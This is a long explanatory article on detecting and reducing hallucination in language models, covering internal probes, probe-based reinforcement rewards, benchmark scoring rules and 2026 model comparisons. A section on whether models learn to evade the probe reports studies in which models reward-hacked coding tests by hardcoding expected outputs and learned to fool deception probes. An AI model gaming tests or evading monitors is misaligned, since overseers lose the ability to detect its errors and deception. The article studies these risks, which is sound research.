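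Semantic entropy scored only 55% in this comparison, probably because a model can give the same answer every time to a question that has no answer. The study of the circuit covers only questions that nobody can answer or that the supplied text doesn't answer, and not wrong answers to questions that have a right one.

The information can also remain in the model after training removes the honest behavior. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which examines when reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches a model to bluff, reports six runs in which the model's honest behavior collapsed on the harder of two tasks. A probe fitted before the training still ranked questions with a derivable answer above those without one 90–95% of the time. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern after ordinary fine-tuning.

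### Neurons that predict false answers

Feed-forward layers consist of many small units called neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. For each response, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output on the words that stated the answer, and separately on the remaining words. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to recognise the answer words of false responses, using a penalty that excluded most neurons.

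Between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons remained and had activity that pointed towards a false answer. On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the classifiers were correct 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions (66–76%). On questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine, they were correct 72–97% of the time for five of the models but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B.

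Gao, Chen and colleagues tested what these neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow a misleading passage, give up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and carry out harmful instructions. Lower factors generally had the opposite effect, though not smoothly in every model. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

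These neurons are a poor target for a simple repair. One of the four tests treats following a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training as a fault, but in retrieval, developers usually want the model to follow the passage. Turning the neurons down could therefore reduce invented answers while making the model less likely to follow the documents it is given. Gao, Chen and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough, because a remedy also has to keep the model useful.

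They then applied the classifiers trained on finished assistants to the corresponding base models. The same neurons still predicted false answers better than chance in all six base models, and post-training had changed these neurons less than most others. These findings agree with Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination begins in pretraining, and suggest that the usual post-training adds caution on top of an existing tendency to answer. But they do not show that the tendency is fixed, because the post-training these models received was not designed to change it.

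### When an error looks like knowledge

A signal that predicts wrong answers may only show that the model has little stored about the subject, not that the answer is false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by separating two kinds of false answer. A model that has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, a guess with no real link to her name. The same model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and that city often appear together in the training data.

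Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called a false answer an associated hallucination if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated hallucination if it didn't. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

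They then tested how often various signals ranked a correct answer above a false one, where 50% is chance. These are the results for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last word of the prompt | 93% | 69% |
| Activations at the subject's name | 91% | 65% |
| Attention to the subject's name | 92% | 58% |
| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% |
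| Popularity of the subject | 87% | 48% |

The best signal for associated errors reached 69%, close to the 66% that Hu and colleagues got from internal activations on the errors in TrapQA. Inside the model, an associated hallucination looks much like correct recall. In both cases, the subject's name produces equally strong activations, and a similar amount of information flows from it to the place where the model writes its answer. The similarity in activations is stronger evidence, because the researchers used the flow of information to define the two kinds of error.

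Training the model to refuse had the same problem. The researchers replaced 1,000 false answers of one kind with refusals and added 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They tested each trained model on 200 new questions of every type.

| Llama's refusals after training | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
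| Trained to refuse associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | – |

The first model learned to refuse most questions that would have led it to guess. But on subjects it had associations with, it refused 28% of the questions that led to errors (associated errors) and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals separated the two no better than chance. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of these errors, which depend on the subject, whereas guesses about unfamiliar subjects have similar activations and so give the model a common pattern to learn.

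Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of its answers about those with the most, where they accounted for nearly a third of all errors. The study used short factual sentences and two small models, so the proportions in a current chatbot could be quite different.

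Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, produced such associations on purpose. They invented 20,000 people with surnames, birthplaces, employers and other details, and trained small models on half of them. They used a number ρ between 0 and 1 to set how closely the surname predicted a detail, as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. At ρ = 0 the surname was irrelevant, and at ρ = 0.9 it determined the detail in at least 90% of cases.

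As ρ rose, every method of detecting hallucinations became less accurate, including probes and measures of the model's uncertainty. Models trained to say "I don't know" about people missing from their training data did so less often, and also recalled fewer facts about the people included in it. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

A model's confidence in such a guess can be reasonable. If ρ is 0.9 and the model has never read about a person, guessing from the surname will be right about nine times in ten. A well-calibrated model should be about 90% confident every time, so its confidence does not distinguish the right guesses from the wrong ones. The user, however, receives each guess as if it were a fact about that person.

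Wang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in large models on SimpleQA. They measured how often names in the question and names in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap rose, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 stated higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often, even when they were wrong. For two open models, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap. Overlap is a rough measure of misleading associations, because it is also high for many true facts.

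These results fit with the earlier ones if the internal signal mostly reflects whether the model is recalling something about the subject. The signal would then be useful for PGGB or Michael Batkin, where the model has little to recall, but would not help much with Obama's birthplace, where a retrieved document is more likely to expose the error.

### Using probes as the reward

Reinforcement learning against hallucination needs a way to score each claim. Checking facts with web searches is slow and expensive, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, scores claims with probes instead. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called RLFR, and tests it on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

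The probes first have to learn what false claims look like. Gemma wrote long answers to questions about history, medicine, law and other subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web searches. It also judged Gemma's attempts to correct its errors. The researchers trained four probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations, and the probes are then used as follows:

1. One probe marks each factual claim in an answer, such as a date or the title of a paper.
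2. Another estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags the doubtful ones.
3. In a separate exchange, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a sentence doing so.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The score, adjusted for whether the sentence is readable and on topic, is the reward.

In one answer, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion, then added that this was wrong and that he had won seven. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the model might have learned only to retract. To prevent this, the researchers penalized it for relying too much on one option, pushing it towards a fixed balance of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

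They estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, and that using Gemini with web search for the same rewards would have cost about $344,000. Gemini's searches are still needed to establish what is true, but the developer pays for them only once, when training the probes.

Goodfire's web article about the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests several reasons why a model needs a reward to use information already in its activations. A model also writes fiction, so it may not treat a request as calling for facts. Ordinary post-training may have rewarded confident invention. Or the parts that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write the answer, which would fit Nguyen and colleagues' results.

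### What the 58% includes

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. That figure is for the complete system, in which the probes keep running after training and corrections appear in the text as the model writes. The table breaks down the 58% into its parts, each given as a percentage of the original model's hallucinations.

| System | Fewer false claims from the trained model itself | Effect of visible corrections on the rest of the answer | Errors corrected or retracted, net | Total |
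|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma with probes | 0% | about 26% | about 5% | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the answer | 10% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections in the answer | 10% | 35% | 12% | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction. Adding the probes to the original model and asking it to reconsider achieved more than half of the full reduction without any reinforcement learning. The training therefore added about 26 percentage points to the complete system's reduction, and most of that gain disappears without the probes.

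The 10% improvement is still evidence of a lasting change. It did not come from making fewer claims, since the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer and the original made 63.6. The reward applied only to how the model handled flagged claims, not to its first drafts, so learning to correct errors apparently made the model slightly less likely to write them. The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks were close to the original's, and the largest drop was two points, on a test of general knowledge.

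The 35% reduction is harder to interpret. A correction can prevent the model from building on an earlier mistake, and it may also make the rest of the answer more careful. With corrections in the text, the number of claims per answer fell 7%, to 59.1. Some of the reduction must therefore come from the model saying less, but 7% fewer claims could not account for all of it.

The system also misses many errors. Of every 100 hallucinations from the trained model, the probes caught 56. The model properly corrected about 12 of those, retracted 20 and handled the other 24 badly. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were not hallucinations. If Cheang and colleagues' results hold for Gemma, many of the 44 hallucinations the probes missed would be errors based on strong associations.

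The test questions came from the same kind of collection as the training questions, so the 10% may not carry over to other uses, such as a long conversation about a contract. Gemini also graded both the final answers and the examples used to train the probes, so a systematic mistake in its grading could have made the improvement look larger than it was. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

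Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses internal signals as a reward for systems that retrieve documents.

### Would a model learn to evade the probe?

Some AI safety researchers object in principle to this kind of training. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe can either stop making false claims or change its activations so that the probe no longer recognises those claims. The second outcome would be worse than no training, because the model would still hallucinate and the developer would have lost a way to detect it. The concern also applies to deliberate deception, which developers hope to detect with probes.

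Goodfire accepts part of this. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, writes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that the most direct method fails. If the training algorithm can trace the probe's score back through the model's activations, it finds and makes small changes that fool the probe.

RLFR blocks that route by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model generates a correction, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe is applied to the copy's activations. The trained model gains no reward by altering its own activations, because the probe isn't applied to them during training. Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates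 were almost the same, though they tested only one training run.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similar result for a different problem, in which a model keeps writing out reasoning after it has settled on its answer. Such reasoning became less common when the researchers used a probe for it during reinforcement learning. After training, the frozen probe still perfectly separated responses with such reasoning from those without it. However, this was an unusually favorable case because the probe made no mistakes even before training, and the probes for corrections in RLFR were less accurate.

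The evidence for the objection comes from tasks where a model can gain by cheating. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks where they could pass the tests by writing the expected results into the program, and penalized them when a probe detected deception. Some models stayed honest, but others remained deceptive and learned to evade the probe, in some cases through changes in their activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) also found that either result is possible.

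Different incentives may explain much of the disagreement. In the coding task, a model that doesn't cheat gives up points, so it can gain by cheating and hiding it. In RLFR, a model loses nothing by retracting a false claim, and no other part of the reward favors keeping it. If a developer also trained a commercial model on users' ratings, and users preferred confident answers to retractions, part of the reward would favor keeping false claims.

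Even with a frozen copy, the model can still learn to evade the probe by writing text that the probe misjudges. The lie detector in the 2025 study mostly followed whether a response was true, but it also relied on some irrelevant cues, and the researchers could write a response by hand that exploited them. RLFR's probes make such mistakes too, and gave a score of 0.785 out of 1 to one of the failed corrections that Prasad and colleagues show. A model trained for long enough might learn what such sentences have in common. RLFR's 360 training steps showed no sign of this, and the share of errors that Gemini judged properly handled kept rising during them. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change the result.

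McGrath proposes using one set of tools to train a model and a different set to test it. Training needs fast tools such as probes, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones. He concedes that both sets may rely on the same assumptions about how models store information, so a model that had learned to evade one might also evade the other. For hallucination, at least, developers can also check the model without looking at its activations, by comparing a sample of its claims with reliable documents. A model that had learned only to satisfy the probe would still get those claims wrong.

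## Would scoring models differently change what they do?

Developers already have several ways to make a model abstain more sensibly, yet the models they release still guess. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks. Developers usually compare versions of a model by the share of questions each gets right. A method that replaces guesses with "I don't know" nearly always loses some right answers along with the wrong ones. The more careful version then scores lower, which gives the developer a reason to leave the method out.

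### Why guessing wins under binary grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a question has k plausible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them. The answers' probabilities of being right then add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/k. Giving that answer earns at least 1/k points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however the model spreads its probabilities and even if it is perfectly calibrated.

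The OpenAI preprint compares two models with the same knowledge. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. If each knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, A scores 60. B gets about 10 of the other 40 right by luck and scores about 70, because its roughly 30 wrong answers lose no points.

A single new test can fix a fault if the fix doesn't lower a model's scores elsewhere. OpenAI gives the example of models that begin too many answers with "Certainly". Abstaining, however, lowers the score on every test with binary grading, so adding one benchmark for hallucination would not be enough to favor models that abstain. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while model B answers 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. On a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, A would score 60 and B would score 40. But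 if a developer averaged that result with nine ordinary benchmarks, B would still lead by 67 to 60. B keeps its lead until a third of the benchmarks penalize errors, which is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the existing tests instead of adding new ones.

### What ten popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, rank models on tests of their own. Together they use ten benchmarks:

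| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice exam questions | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning problems with fixed answers | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Mathematics problems | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as avoiding commas | Practically none |
| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many fields | None |
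| WildBench | Replying to real users' messages | Little |

Even WildBench, which uses a language model to grade each response on a ten-point scale, may score a hallucination above an honest reply. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair one that has faults such as hallucinations. Elsewhere, automatic graders can add to the problem by marking long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics.

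The survey covers prominent tests and is not a random sample. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some reward abstention. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But companies advertise their models with the same few benchmarks the survey covers. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published scores on all three.

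It is harder to show that this grading is why models still hallucinate. A binary reward in training can eliminate abstention, as Gao and colleagues found with KARL, but a benchmark score affects models less directly, by influencing the people who decide what to train and release. Kalai and colleagues' main example shows that this influence is limited. GPT-5-mini answered fewer of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly than the older o4-mini, but OpenAI released it anyway. Developers evidently care about more than accuracy and can resist pressure from benchmarks.

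### Putting the penalty in the question

Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and researchers have studied such penalties for machines since at least 1970. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the question omits the scoring rules, whether or not the evaluator later applies a penalty.

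Their rubrics offer credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, the score s can be rescaled to

s′ = (s − t)/(1 − t)

When t is 0.75, a right answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses 3. Both versions rank models identically and set the same 75% threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues chose the version with credit because it is easier to understand.

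Stating the rule matters because a hidden penalty partly measures whether a model's usual level of caution happens to match it. A model that guesses freely would do badly under a hidden penalty, even if it would have abstained on being told the rule. A cautious model has the opposite problem when accuracy alone counts. Kalai and colleagues demonstrate this with the two OpenAI models, which they ran once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure:

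| Share of SimpleQA questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The figures for the plain questions differ somewhat from those OpenAI published earlier, but the pattern is the same. o4-mini leads when the models aren't told the scoring rule, and GPT-5-mini leads slightly when both are told that wrong answers carry no penalty. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, which is a rough estimate of how many right answers it had been missing by abstaining. Only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

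### An experiment on the incentive to adopt a fix

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether different scoring would give developers a reason to adopt a simple remedy, the consistency check mentioned earlier. They used all of SimpleQA and four leading models of early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the check, the model answers twice and compares its answers. If they agree, the system gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

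They ran every model with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then with open rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. They also rescored the answers to the plain questions with a one-point penalty for each error. The table shows average scores per question for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Score without → with the check | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
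|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check is good at filtering out wrong answers, but it lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject it. Gemini's scores imply that it originally got 71 of every 100 plain questions right and 28 wrong, and that with the check it got 61 right and 9 wrong. The check therefore withheld about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Abstaining at random on as many questions would have withheld about 21 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

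With a penalty of 1, the check raises every model's score whether or not the question includes the rule. GPT-5, Grok and Claude gain more from the check when the question omits the rule. An unstated penalty would therefore have been enough to reverse the incentive in this experiment.

Without the check, stating the penalty in an open rubric raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, so both models adjusted their answers to the rule. A higher score of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) points out that different incentives can change the mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers on the same tasks. It recommends reporting the two kinds separately to show whether a model's ability has changed or only its threshold for answering.

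The open rubric also removes the conflict with accuracy. When there is no penalty, the model is told to guess and so cannot abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore replaced the check with a prompt to choose the better of the model's two answers. The gains of one or two points in the third column come from this prompt, not from abstaining on inconsistent answers, which cannot improve accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four had negative scores, worse than the zero they would have scored by always abstaining. A negative score means that more than 1/(1 + L) of the answers given were wrong, where L is the penalty. At a penalty of 3, the models were told that only answers with a better than 75% chance of being right were worth giving, yet more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong. At a penalty of 9, where the required confidence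 was 90%, more than a tenth were wrong. The check improved the scores at both penalties. These results fit the earlier finding by Zong and colleagues that raising a stated penalty from 1 point to 100 hardly changed GPT-5 mini's selective error.

The experiment shows that adding penalties can make a remedy raise a developer's headline score instead of lowering it. It does not show that a model developed under such scores would hallucinate less in ordinary use, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any models or follow any developer's decisions. A direct test would take one base model, develop one version under each kind of score, and compare them on questions that don't mention points. The outcome is uncertain because a model trained with open rubrics might learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions scoring, much as Moon's models responded to the wording of an instruction. When Wu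 and colleagues tried to train a model with stated thresholds, it abstained about equally often at all of them.

### Who has changed their scoring?

Some prominent evaluators have begun to penalize errors. Anthropic now reports a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, in the system cards it publishes with new models. Kalai and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the net score was the key measure on three sets of factual questions in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one set, hard questions that Anthropic had people write, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9%, and was therefore wrong on 27%, for a net score of about 33.

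Reporting a net score does not necessarily make a company's models more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. The extra answers were presumably right about half the time, which is the break-even point when each wrong answer subtracts one point. A developer who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good would need a larger penalty.

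Leaderboards have also changed. Artificial Analysis ranks models from all the major companies with its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. By March 2026, it had included AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of the index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes that version as a response to a different problem: the best models had nearly mastered the older tests. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

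This gives models a reason to abstain on that test. If a model gets 40% of the questions right and 30% wrong and abstains on the rest, answering another question raises its index score only when its chance of being right is above about 59%. But the rest of the index gives models little reason to abstain. For example, a revised form of Humanity's Last Exam, called HLE-Diamond, makes up 10% of the index. Models are asked to state their confidence, but the score counts only right answers.

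The index can also fall when a very accurate model gives more right answers. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong, which contributes 10.04 points to the index. If it had correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its accuracy would have risen to 80%. But its hallucination rate would also have risen, from 57% to 60%, because the same number of errors would be divided by a smaller number of questions not answered correctly. Its contribution would have fallen to 10.00 points. The loss is tiny, but a score meant to reward reliable knowledge should not fall when a model replaces an abstention with a right answer, and the net score does not.

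But a net score can hide frequent guessing. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Claude Fable 5 came out, it led AA-Omniscience on net score but ranked 15th on hallucination rate. It answered enough questions correctly to outweigh its wrong guesses. Someone choosing a model for obscure questions that even the best model can rarely answer would need both numbers.

Once a benchmark affects rankings, developers may also train on its published questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, so there was no sign that models had learned the public answers.

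The strictest change is in a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Models produce legal documents from source files, and judges compare each document with those sources. Any material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero, even if the document meets every other requirement. A model that submits nothing also scores zero, so the benchmark rewards careful work more than declining the task.

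### Users rarely state the stakes

People hardly ever tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics better reflect real use. They also accept that the harm an error does depends on the situation. An invented acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for an elevator could lead to an injury. OpenAI's published principles for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but they don't specify how much better each is than the next.

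One reply is that whoever deploys the model can set the threshold instead of the user. A hospital could put a strict threshold in its chatbot's system prompt, and a quiz game company could put in a lenient one. Open rubrics would test whether a model can follow such settings. So far the evidence is mixed, given the negative scores at high penalties. In a cruder example from the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 invented dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though the prompt told it to respond only if it knew.

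Kalai and colleagues also suggest benchmarks that describe a realistic situation without stating the penalty for errors, and score answers by the harm an error would do there. That would test whether a model can judge the stakes. But people would have to agree on how harmful each error is, and open rubrics exist partly to avoid that argument.

### Would people use a model that admits ignorance?

Companies may also worry that customers will prefer a competitor that always gives an answer. On the plain questions in the experiment, Gemini abstained about 1% of the time without the check and 30% with it. Roughly a third of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. Users would notice the refusals but could not tell which ones had prevented an error. SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions, so the difference would be smaller in everyday conversation.

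Neither Kalai and colleagues nor OpenAI's article on the research provides data on whether people would abandon a more cautious chatbot. The answer probably depends on the customer. The legal benchmark suggests that some professional buyers care a great deal about hallucinations, since a lawyer who files an invented precedent may face serious consequences. Someone looking for story ideas has little reason to prefer a model that declines to answer.

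A model can also express doubt without refusing, as Yona and colleagues propose. Kalai and colleagues agree that sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained is a simplification, and would like benchmarks to give suitable credit for answers that begin "I would guess". This would let a company keep offering guesses to people who want them. But scoring becomes harder, because a grader has to decide how much doubt a phrase expresses and whether that much doubt was justified.

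### The cost of checking

The consistency check takes three calls to the model instead of one. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy* lists costs of $2,621 for the four models and $158 for grading. It lists GPT-5.2, whereas the article lists GPT-5. Each model answered every question twice in five conditions and compared its answers, making about 15 calls per question. The average call therefore cost about one cent, from about a quarter of a cent for Claude to one and a half cents for Grok.

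At that price, the check adds about two cents to a question. That is trivial for a law firm, but a company whose free chatbot answered a billion questions a day would spend another $20 million daily. The check would cost less for simple questions, since much of the expense came from the models' reasoning about hard ones. A company could also reserve the check for questions about specific facts.

This objection applies to repeated answers more than to penalized scoring. A benchmark that penalizes errors would reward abstaining just as readily whether a model was trained to do it or relied on the check, and the training needs no repeated answers. OpenAI also argues that knowing one's limits takes much less computation than knowing the answers. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little must estimate whether it has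 learned enough to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a small model called LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, though it may have achieved this by declining almost every question.

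## Have the newest models improved for lasting reasons?

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, the leading models gave several right answers for every wrong one. Some of that improvement comes from greater factual knowledge and some from less guessing, and the balance differs between Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

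### Scores in autumn 2026

The table shows five models' results per hundred questions on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The effort setting controls how long a model thinks before it answers.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | 65–79 | 12–21 | 9–14 | 14–24% |
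| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The rates for Opus and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus's accuracy follows from its rate and its net score of 48. If a is the share of questions it got right, then a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, so a is about 0.65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Astra's rate and ranks its accuracy second to Fable 5.2's, so Astra's accuracy is between 65% and 79%.

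Fable and Astra have the highest hallucination rates of the models compared here, but they also give the most correct answers. Opus answered about 20 more questions per hundred than Carbon, getting 7 more right and 13 more wrong.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a lower figure for Carbon but does not give the effort setting. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% with medium effort, and the 11% figure is for high effort, so both are probably correct.

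The two settings use the same model, so a rate can nearly triple without any change in training. The difference is too large to be chance. If a model failed to answer n questions correctly and h is its hallucination rate, the standard error of the rate is about

√(h(1 − h)/n)

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Argon failed to answer about 1,560 of them correctly, which gives a standard error of half a percentage point. The gap between 4.2% and 4% could therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 11% is too large for that.

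The benchmark version also matters. Argon's rate on the original version was 15% at the same effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). For version 1.1, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Argon's rate fell to 4%, but the rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only fell from 51% to 50%. One possible reason is that a cautious model makes so few mistakes that faulty questions account for many of them. There is no simple way to convert rates from one version to the other.

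### Turning a rate into counts

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows why the hallucination rate should be read alongside accuracy. It answered 57% of the questions on the original version correctly, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the questions it didn't get right, which were 43 of every 100. Of those 43, it got about 37 wrong (0.86 × 43) and abstained or was partly right on the other 6.

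GPT-5.5 gives about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 57 correctly and gives false answers to 86% of the other 43, or about 37. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reports a ratio of 1.51 because it divides 86 by 57, although the two percentages are shares of different totals.

Carbon at high effort had almost the same accuracy, 58%. Its 11% rate applies to the other 42 questions, so it got about 5 wrong and abstained or was partly right on 37. The two models were tested on different versions of the test, but the difference in how often they guessed is far too large for that to explain.

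Suppose a successor to GPT-5.5 had scored 70% on the same questions with the same rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it would have got 26 wrong and abstained on 4. It would know more than GPT-5.5 and give users about 11 fewer false answers, but its rate would be unchanged. Now suppose the successor had stayed at 57% accuracy while its rate fell to 23%. It would have got 10 wrong and abstained on 33, which suggests the same knowledge and much less guessing. If accuracy and wrong answers had both fallen by a third, the successor would only have been answering fewer questions.

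### Three families of models

Real models rarely fit one of these patterns exactly. The next table uses only the original version of the benchmark, so all its results are based on the same questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 56 | 39 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 50 | 8 | 42 |
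| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 59 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 67 | 24 | 9 |

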